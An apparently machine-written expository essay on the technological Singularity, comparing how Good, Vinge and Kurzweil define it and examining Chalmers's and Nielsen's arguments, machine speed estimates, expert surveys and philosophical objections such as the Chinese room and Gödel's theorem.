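# The Step from Biological to Machine Intelligence on the Way to the Singularity

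## The Singularity and the steps said to lead to it

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a predicted period in which machine intelligence, or human intelligence merged with machines, changes the world faster than unaided humans can follow. In most accounts, engineers first build a machine that can do the intellectual work humans do. Machines then become better at that work than any human. After that, progress becomes too fast for people to match, because the minds doing the research are wholly or partly machine.

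Three authors did the most to shape the idea of the Singularity: I. J. Good, a British statistician; Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction; and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on AI at Google. They do not all define it the same way, so anyone asking how near it is has to say whose definition they mean.

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a quantity outgrows every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, seems to have been the first to apply it to history. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human affairs. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*,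 quotes this and remarks that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, without any minds greater than human. Vinge considered those minds essential to the Singularity. He thought that without them the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

### Runaway design, a limit to prediction, or a merger

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine can design a better machine than any person could, and that machine can then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough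 to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The definition requires more ability than the argument needs. A machine could set off the explosion by being good at designing thinking machines, even if it were very bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) sketches an earlier version with this lower threshold, in which the explosion follows once a machine is good enough to design a better one. Neither version shows that each redesign brings as large a gain as the one before, which a runaway also requires.

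Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in print in an opinion column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings. Ten years later, in an essay for a NASA symposium, he kept the idea of a runaway increase in intelligence but emphasized what he gave as the Singularity's cause, the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence" by whatever means. Computers might reach that level, as might large networks together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might also grow so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

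Vinge called the event the Singularity because he thought people could not foresee what lay beyond it. He described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals can adapt and invent, he reasoned, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would be as different from present-day humans as humans are from animals. He said that writers of "hard" science fiction like himself, who try to work out concretely what technology will do, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

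Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and human technology. It is a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, growth rates stay finite and the growth curve has no break in it. The curve looks vertical only to people whose minds have not sped up along with everything else, and Kurzweil expects human minds to speed up. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that nanotechnology will extend the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and give people millions of times the computing power they were born with. He now defines the Singularity as this event.

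The versions of the Singularity differ in what would count as its happening. Machines that designed their own successors without help would amount to Good's intelligence explosion, even if nobody ever connected a brain to a computer. A drug that made people superhumanly intelligent would fit Vinge's version without any thinking machine, but it would not affect Good's argument. Neither event would be enough for Kurzweil's 2024 version.

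Good, Vinge and Kurzweil also disagree about what would happen to people. Good expected the intelligence explosion to leave human intelligence "far behind". Vinge warned that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil thinks people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. He also worries less about the limits of prediction. In a Q&A on his 2005 book, he grants that it is hard to see past the Singularity, but notes that people draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. On Vinge's view, that comparison seems too hopeful, since nobody has a theory of what a superhuman mind would choose to do that is comparable to physicists' theory of black holes.

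### The order of events

Along the route that runs through thinking machines, all three authors assume the same order:

1. Human-level machine intelligence: a machine that can do the intellectual work humans can.
2. Superintelligence: an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an older name for it.
3. The Singularity, in whichever sense the author gives the word.

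Accounts of the Singularity differ on how far apart the steps are. I. J. Good placed human-level intelligence and superintelligence very close together. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary attainments would be a waste of money. But he replied that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He called the factor of two "fairly probable" but gave no calculation.

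Vinge likewise had "little doubt" that more intelligent beings would follow shortly after a machine equal to a human. For him, the arrival of those beings is the Singularity, so the second and third events are the same. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Kurzweil leaves the longest gap between human-level machines, which he dates to 2029, and the Singularity, which he dates to 2045. In the 2005 text, an interviewer asks him whether machines that match human intelligence would be the Singularity, and he answers that this is "just the precursor". He says such machines will have access to their own designs and will improve themselves in ever shorter cycles, until people without enhancement can no longer follow technical progress.

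The phrase "better than any human" is imprecise. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind much like a human one that runs very much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. It is far from clear that such a mind would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured only weak superhumanity. The distinction matters because faster hardware might well be enough for weak superhumanity, while strong superhumanity presumably needs a better design.

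### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil fits the Singularity into a history of the universe, which he divides by where information resides. Each epoch uses the information processing of the one before it to create the next. In the 2005 version, Kurzweil lists them as follows:

- Epoch 1, physics and chemistry: atomic structures hold information.
- Epoch 2, biology: DNA holds it.
- Epoch 3, brains: patterns of neural activity hold it.
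- Epoch 4, technology: humans store it in the designs of hardware and software.
- Epoch 5, the merger of technology and human intelligence: technology masters the methods of biology, including those of the human brain.
- Epoch 6, "the universe wakes up": intelligence, by then mostly nonbiological, spreads beyond the Earth and turns matter and energy to computation.

("Nonbiological intelligence" is Kurzweil's term for intelligence that runs on computers instead of living cells.)

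In this scheme, humanity is now in the fourth epoch. Kurzweil writes that it will enter the fifth when a machine passes the Turing test, in which the machine must pass for a human in a typed conversation. He has predicted since 1999 that this will happen by 2029. In the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain he credits with abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By 2045, the year he gives for the Singularity, he expects this connection to have extended human minds many millions of times over.

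The scheme is not quite consistent. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity will begin with the fifth epoch. If the fifth epoch begins in 2029, the Singularity would seem to begin then too. The most likely reading is that a process starts in 2029 and its results become overwhelming in 2045. In a video for Big Think, an online outlet, Kurzweil gives a stricter condition for the fifth epoch. He says it is when people merge with the intelligence they have created, which requires both machines equal to humans and the nanotechnology to put them inside bodies and brains. A machine that passed the Turing test would meet only the first requirement.

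### Two transitions in one phrase

The phrase "the transition from biological to machine intelligence" has the same ambiguity. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil's description of the last phase of humanity's transformation combines two projects. People first rebuild their natural intelligence "on a more powerful digital substrate" and then merge with the result. A substrate is the physical material, such as neurons or silicon, in which a process runs.

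Rebuilding intelligence on a digital substrate and merging humans with the resulting machine are separate projects. The first is work for computer engineers and AI researchers, while the second, which would alter people themselves, is work for surgeons, neuroscientists and builders of very small devices. Kurzweil's plan requires the rebuilding to come first, but machines could match and surpass human beings in every intellectual task without any change to human brains. Progress on one project is therefore poor evidence about the other. What follows is mainly about the rebuilding.

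### The Turing test, and which human "human-level" means

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with something an experimenter could try. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that looks and voices give nothing away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

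In the usual form of the Turing test today, judges converse by text with a machine and with humans on any subject, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He did not offer those figures as a pass mark. Kurzweil notes that Turing never specified how to run the test. For a bet on the 2029 date, he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil calls much more difficult than other interpretations. Whether a machine has passed the test therefore depends a good deal on who judges it and for how long.

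Turing's test rewards seeming human, which is slightly different from being capable. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine built for the test would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since accuracy would give it away. He also admitted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does, and such a machine could fail the test.

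Kurzweil argues that a machine will have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, so machines at that level will far surpass the best humans in most fields. This is convincing for arithmetic and the recall of facts. In other fields, it is a claim about the machines he expects people to build, because a typed conversation gives a judge little chance to find out whether the respondent could run a laboratory or design a chip.

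"Human-level machine intelligence" is the broader standard, since it is defined by the work a machine can do. It doesn't specify which human sets the level, and that choice can change the date at which machines meet the standard by years. In chess, machines had reached the level of the average person by 1993 at the latest, when Vinge wrote that programs played better than almost all humans. They reached the level of the best expert in 1997, when, as Kurzweil recounts, a computer beat Garry Kasparov, who had scorned computer chess in 1992 as the world's leading player.

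Even in chess, a narrow game with fixed rules, machines met the two standards at least four years apart. The choice of standard matters more for the intelligence explosion, because the average person cannot design a computer. A machine that equalled the average person in every field would be human-level by one standard but still unable to design machines, which Good's argument requires it to do.

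## Why reaching human level is ranked the hardest step

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil place most of the difficulty of reaching the Singularity in building a machine that matches human intelligence, though they mostly imply this. Vinge wrote in 1993 that most of the controversy in AI so far was about whether people could "create human equivalence in a machine". If they could, he expected more intelligent beings to follow shortly, so all the doubt in his argument is about the first step. Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only about twice as much as an ordinary one also suggests that the first step is the hardest.

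Vinge came closest to calling this step the hardest when he compared AI with a rival route, in which computers and networks amplify human minds. He thought that route was very likely much easier, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". It starts with human-level intelligence, whereas AI researchers have to work out what a human mind is and then build one. The ranking therefore applies only to the AI route.

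Kurzweil calls machines that equal humans "just the precursor" and says they will then "soar past" human intelligence. He expects this because information technology will keep accelerating and machines can share what they know instantly.

### Three senses of "hardest"

The "hardest" step could mean the one least likely to succeed, the slowest, or the least understood. These often go together, but not always. Engineers boring a tunnel through well-surveyed rock may need ten years and still be almost certain to finish. A chemist looking for a new catalyst may have no idea what will work and find one next week.

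Kurzweil expects both the hardware and the software for human-level machines by the end of the 2020s. He thinks the hard part is understanding how the brain does its work. In 2005 he wrote that most informed observers had come to accept his hardware forecasts, and that the controversy had moved to the brain's algorithms. Vinge also expected developing the software to be "a tricky process", with many false starts.

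Vinge concluded from this that if software is the slow part, human-level machines will arrive only after computers have become substantially more powerful than brains. The next step might then be quick, because the first successful program would presumably have more computing power than it needed, and its owners could run it faster than a person thinks.

The ranking depends on software being the slow part. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom blamed hardware for AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers then had computers about as powerful as an insect's brain, so he thought no program could have succeeded. If hardware remained the obstacle until AI reached human level, a human-level program would appear as soon as computers could barely run it, with no computing power to spare.

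### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the argument into explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He uses three terms:

- AI: a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+: a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++: superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

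The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these periods to be cautious, and thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Every claim is also subject to the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest.

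Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise. He supports it by arguing that people will be able to emulate the brain, and that they should be able to produce what unguided evolution produced.

The second premise, the extension premise, depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If developers reach human level by machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, since a more accurate emulation of a brain is only a better copy. How easy it is to go beyond human level therefore depends on the method people use to reach it.

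The third, the amplification premise, is Good's intelligence explosion with its main assumption made explicit. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1 to the 49th power is about 107. Chalmers also considers the possibility that the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, in which case the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

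Chalmers's ranking of the steps depends on what "hardest" means. The first step takes longest, as he allows centuries for it but only decades for each of the others. It is also the step people understood least in 2010, when he was writing. He considered software the biggest bottleneck and said that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and optimistic predictions by a method's pioneers had repeatedly ended in disappointment. AI has changed a great deal since then.

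Chalmers, however, does not single out the first step when he asks where the argument might fail. He calls the proportionality thesis, which supports the third premise, the most crucial assumption in the case for amplification. The obstacle he considers most likely is motivational. People may decide not to build such machines, or the machines may decide not to build successors, and either decision could halt progress before or after human level.

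His critics did not concentrate on the first step either. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, responded to 26 commentaries on his paper. He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, three of whom engaged with his arguments in detail:

- Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, attacked the first premise. He suggested that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate before long.
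- Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked the third, on the grounds that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain in each generation. This is correct, but it moves the dispute to whether the gains would really stay that large.
- Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher, used the theory of computation against both ends of the argument. He held that AI cannot reach human level, and that ordinary computers could never create the more powerful class of machine that he thought superintelligence would need. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, which leaves plenty of room for improvement within it.

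Among these three critics, a very small sample, the controversy was as much about what happens after human level as about reaching it, which differs from Vinge's 1993 description of the field.

### Nielsen's three probabilities

To say that a step is the least likely to succeed, one has to compare probabilities. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, provides a simple way to do so. He divides Vinge's sequence into three events:

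- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence, say within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon become far more intelligent than humans.
- C: this transforms the world so much that it becomes utterly unrecognizable. This is the Singularity.

B can happen only if A does, and C only if B does. The probability of the Singularity is therefore

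p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) is the probability of B given that A has happened.

Nielsen gives ranges that he thinks a reasonable person could defend, rather than arguing for particular values. His ranges are 0.1 to 0.9 for p(A), the same for p(B|A), and 0.2 to 0.9 for p(C|B). Multiplying the lowest values gives a probability of 0.002 for the Singularity, and multiplying the highest gives about 0.73. For people of moderate views he narrows the ranges to 0.2–0.8, 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.8, which gives a probability of roughly 1 to 50 per cent.

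He avoids the extremes because nobody understands human thought well enough to justify them. Putting p(A) at 0.01 would require some deep insight into why machines cannot think, while putting it at 0.99 would mean ruling out unknown bottlenecks and the collapse of civilization within the century. He reasons in much the same way about self-improvement.

Because Nielsen gives p(A) and p(B|A) the same range, his estimates do not make human-level intelligence the hardest step. Someone who believes that it is could choose, purely as an illustration, 0.4 for p(A) and 0.8 for each of the others:

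0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256

The first factor, the probability of reaching human-level machine intelligence, is the lowest, so making it certain would raise the overall probability the most. If someone built a human-level machine tomorrow, this person's probability for the Singularity would rise from about 26 per cent to 64 per cent. Proof that human-level intelligence must lead to rapid self-improvement would raise it only to 32 per cent.

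Another person might choose 0.8 for human-level machines and 0.4 for self-improvement. The product is again 0.256, so two people can give the Singularity the same probability but disagree about which step is hardest.

The conditional form can also lead people to rate the later step as easy without any evidence about it. To estimate p(B|A), one has to imagine a world in which researchers have already discovered how to build a human-level mind. Nobody knows what they would have learned on the way, but it is easy to assume that it would be enough for the next step too.

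### Why machines are expected to pass humans soon

The positive case for a quick second step is that a machine with human reasoning would also have the advantages of a computer. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of these from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The main ones are:

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the parts | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | A chip runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
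| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, limited by the skull and the energy supply | As large as a warehouse, or larger |
| Working memory | Four or five items at a time | Potentially much larger |
| Endurance | Tires after hours and decays after decades | Does not tire or age in this way |
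| Copying | Slow, and each new brain starts out helpless | Fast, and each copy has all the skills of the original |
| Shared learning | Years of teaching | Machines exchange data files |
| Redesign | Experiments on living brains are difficult | Developers can change the software and test it |

Copying and shared learning do not depend on fast chips. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom noted that once one machine excels in some field, later machines can equal it immediately by loading the numbers that store what it has learned, while a human expert's students have to start almost from the beginning. The 2014 list adds that machines can swap knowledge directly only if they store it in a standard format, which the first brain emulations would not do.

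The 1998 paper gives two further reasons to expect a short gap. Even if nobody improved the software, the machine would think twice as fast whenever hardware speed doubled, which Bostrom expected to happen every 18 months. He also thought funding would surge, because improvements to AI become far more valuable once it reaches human level.

Speed is the most dramatic of these advantages. In *What about the Singularity?*, computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2006) imagines that his lab completes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday, and everyone leaves to celebrate without shutting down the computers. If the machine thinks a million times as fast as a person, it has had 72 million hours, or over 8,200 years, to decide what to do next by the time they return at noon on Monday. Kuipers adds that it has more than likely gone insane from boredom. In Vinge's terms this is only weak superhumanity,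 since the machine is no more intelligent than it was on Friday unless it has used the time to make itself more intelligent.

The factor of a million comes from comparing neurons with chips, and is a poor guide to how fast existing AI systems think. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* adds up the delays in a language model. An AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, but one efficient matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes around 100 microseconds. A typical model performs some 200 of these in sequence to produce a single token, which is a word or part of a word. That takes 20 milliseconds, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second, perhaps twenty times the speed of a fast typist. Extra chips let it serve more users at once but do not shorten this sequence.

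Direct measurement also gives a modest figure. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed people and AI agents on the same tasks. On the tasks both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time, making them between eight and nine times as fast. At that rate, Kuipers's machine would have done less than four weeks of thinking by Monday.

These figures describe particular systems, and later ones could be much faster. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that no law of nature makes human thought a speed limit, and points to chips built for very quick responses. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calculates that a machine using existing transistors could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if a transistor had to switch a thousand times in a row to do the work of one neural spike.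 That would turn Kuipers's weekend into about 82 years. This claim is only about what is physically possible, and the first human-level machine might even be slower than a person. A commenter on the clock-speed post recalls that in 1997 chess programs on ordinary computers could match the top players only if they had far more time.

### What "soon after" assumes

AI researchers have been less confident than Vinge that the second step would be quick. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts how soon after reaching human-level intelligence machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. A group of highly cited AI researchers gave lower estimates of 5 and 50 per cent.

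A decade later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported medians of 10 and 60 per cent on a similar question. Its respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, so opinions may well have changed. As they stand, the surveys give moderate support to Chalmers's "within decades" and very little to a gap of a year or two.

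The history of particular skills is mixed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that machines took 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner, in 1957, to a rating above the best human's, in 2006. Kasparov's defeat nine years earlier had not shown that the computer was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives a figure of more than 30 years for that game. In image classification, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), machines needed over 14 years to equal an untrained person but only three more to equal a trained one.

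Human engineers made all of this progress, so these cases cannot show what would happen once machines did the engineering. They are better evidence about Chalmers's second premise, which covers the distance from the average person to the best. In chess and Go, that distance turned out to be large.

How hard the first step looks depends partly on how an author defines "human-level." If it means equal to the average person, much of the work still lies ahead when machines get there. If it means equal to the best human in every field, machines get there only when their weakest ability reaches that standard, and by then they will have passed people in most other fields. The next step then looks short, partly because this definition puts most of the work in the first step.

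The idea that intelligence lies on a single line is doubtful. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one quantity by which every mind can be ranked, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length in his books. If there is no such quantity, machines will not reach human level at any one moment, and it is hard to say what would come soon after.

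Chalmers anticipated this problem and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only an ability that amplifies itself. Programming might be one, if good programmers can write programs that program better than they do. An explosion in that ability would improve other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, only to the extent that they are linked to it, and he considers the strength of those links an open question.

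He also points out that the process could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, although he doubts that such systems exist. This is close to Good's 1959 version of the explosion, in which the step that matters is building a machine that is good at designing machines, whether or not it matches people at anything else.

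## Whether human-level reasoning needs a biological brain

Whether a machine matches people at everything or is good only at designing other machines, it would have to reason without living tissue. The first condition for the AI route is therefore that reasoning depends on a system's organisation, and that a non-biological system can have the right organisation. If this is false, computers cannot take the first step, however fast they become.

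The view behind this condition is functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states. Pain, on this view, is the state that injury normally causes and that makes a creature wince and want relief. The definition does not depend on what the creature is made of. Clocks are defined in a similar way, by their ability to keep time, whether they use a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal.

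If functionalism is right, two very different systems can be in the same mental state, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisability. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) traces the computer version of this idea to Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. Putnam observed that the same program can run on different hardware and that the same psychological state seems to occur in different organisms. He thought the best explanation of both facts was that psychological states are computational states. His argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it can be rejected if there is a better one.

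The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that multiple realisability does not mean every material will do. A clock's spring, for example, cannot be made of butter. The argument for human-level AI requires only the weaker claim that silicon will do.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about consciousness rather than reasoning. Seth treats intelligence as what a system can do, and consciousness as the fact that being the system feels like something. Functionalism is easier to believe about reasoning than about consciousness, because people judge reasoning mostly by its results. They can check whether a proof is correct regardless of what wrote it, but they can't check in the same way whether a system feels pain.

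Some objections imply that a machine could not do the intellectual work that humans do, while others imply only that it would do the work without understanding or feeling anything. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can do the work, so only the first kind of objection counts against it.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers gives an argument that a machine could do the work. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs:

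1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He thinks the possibility of emulation follows from physics, because if a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy, it can simulate anything built out of them. The third premise is almost true by definition, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

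The premise about emulation combines the claim that it is possible with the claim that it will come "before long." Physics supports only the first claim. Any practical emulation would have to leave out most of the brain's physics, and its builders would have to know what they could safely omit. An article in The New Atlantis raises the question of which physical properties of the brain are irrelevant to a complete simulation of the mind. Neuroscientists can't yet answer it, so the predicted timing is a guess.

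Another doubt about simulation is technical, since Seth notes that digital computers can only approximate some processes, such as those that vary continuously or involve chance. In a chaotic system, a tiny initial error can grow until the simulation behaves very differently from the original. This would prevent an accurate forecast of what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but it seems much less serious for reasoning. Brains are noisy themselves, and an emulation that diverged from its original might still think as well as the original does.

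The remaining objection is that the brain is not a machine. If something nonphysical helps control behaviour, and people can neither emulate nor create it, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, but finds little evidence for this far stronger form. He does not rule it out entirely because people know so little about the brain.

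Even if the emulation argument failed, machines might still reason in some other way. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without copying what the brain does when a person adds. The argument is that emulating a brain would be enough to produce human-level reasoning, not that it is the only way.

### The Chinese room

The most famous objection accepts that a machine might perform perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used the example of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could do the same, using stored information about restaurants.

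Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by shape alone and choosing which ones to hand back. He does not know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the people who write them so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

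Searle argues against what he calls "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He does not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying minds. Kurzweil also used "strong AI" in his 2005 book, but he meant machines with abilities at or beyond the human level, so a machine could be strong AI in his sense but not in Searle's. Anna Sarosiek's *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025) draws the same contrast between Searle's notion and the human-level AI of Kurzweil's 2024 book.

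Searle discusses several replies that he had met when he presented the example:

- **The whole system understands.** The man is only one part, and the understanding belongs to the man, the rules and the paper together. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.
- **The program needs a robot body.** A camera and limbs would connect the symbols to the world. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and he would not know that some of the symbols he handed back were moving a leg.
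- **The program could simulate a Chinese speaker's neurons.** Searle replaces the symbols with water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse and the man opens and closes valves according to the rules. The right answers come out, but he finds it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

Searle's reply that the man could memorise the rules is less decisive than he thinks. He assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does, which defenders of the systems reply deny. He also relies on an intuition about a man who has memorised all the rules for fluent conversation, which no real person could do. Searle complains in turn that his opponents simply insist that the system must understand, so neither side offers the other much beyond its own intuition.

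The outcome of this debate matters little for the Singularity. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so Chalmers sets the objection aside and counts only behaviour. He argues that apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not a mind produced them. A room like Searle's could start Good's intelligence explosion by producing better chip designs than any engineer, even if nothing in it understood chips.

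Searle leaves open whether non-biological materials could produce a mind. He calls this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than chlorophyll's. He denies only that a program could produce a mind by itself.

Recent versions of the objection have the same limit. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) argues that computation is a description that a conscious observer imposes on a physical process. On this view, voltages in a chip count as ones and zeros only because somebody reads them that way, so computation cannot produce experience. He distinguishes simulating a mind, which he treats as behavioural mimicry, from physically having one. He accepts that an artificial system could be conscious if its physical make-up produced the consciousness.

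Searle remarked that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers agrees, but replies that a simulated computer is still a computer. A simulation keeps the properties that depend only on how a system is organised, but not others, such as wetness. Philosophers disagree about which kind of property consciousness is. Reasoning is a much easier case, because a simulated chess player makes real chess moves and can win real games.

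### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists have their own thought experiment, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Because each part affects its neighbours as the original did, the person's behaviour stays the same, even once the whole brain is silicon. Functionalists then ask what has happened to the person's consciousness.

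Chalmers accepts that full consciousness remains throughout the replacement, because he finds the two alternatives he considers implausible. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny part would have to end it, which he finds extremely unlikely. If it faded gradually, people with badly degraded experience would sincerely insist that nothing had changed, which he also finds hard to believe.

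Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's reply that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, it would change as the material changed, and the person might not notice. Both the objection and the thought experiment are only about experience. The thought experiment assumes that behaviour stays the same, so it cannot be evidence that silicon can produce that behaviour.

Other critics challenge that stipulation, and their objections bear on performance. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that living and non-living parts would inevitably work differently, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine details of timing all influence neurons. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule in the brain that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Seth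 adds a 2023 finding that some neural spikes help protect the cell from damaging by-products of its own metabolism. A silicon part would have no such by-products, but it would still have to fire those spikes because neighbouring neurons would otherwise not receive them.

These details make an exact silicon neuron look very hard to build, perhaps impossible, but they do not show that reasoning requires one. An emulation only needs to reproduce behaviour approximately, and a machine that is not an emulation does not need any counterpart to a neuron's chemistry.

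### Gödel's theorem

One mathematical argument, if sound, would limit how well machines can perform. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any formal system, meaning one whose rules a machine could follow, leaves some true statements unproved if it is capable of basic arithmetic and never proves a contradiction. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and concluded that no machine is equal to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

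The usual reply is that people can see the statement is true only if they know the system is consistent. They may know this for a simple system, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it for one complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Turing had already written in 1950 that nobody had proved human intellects are free of the limits that apply to machines. People make mistakes and contradict themselves, so a machine could match every real mathematician even if it fell short of Lucas's ideal one.

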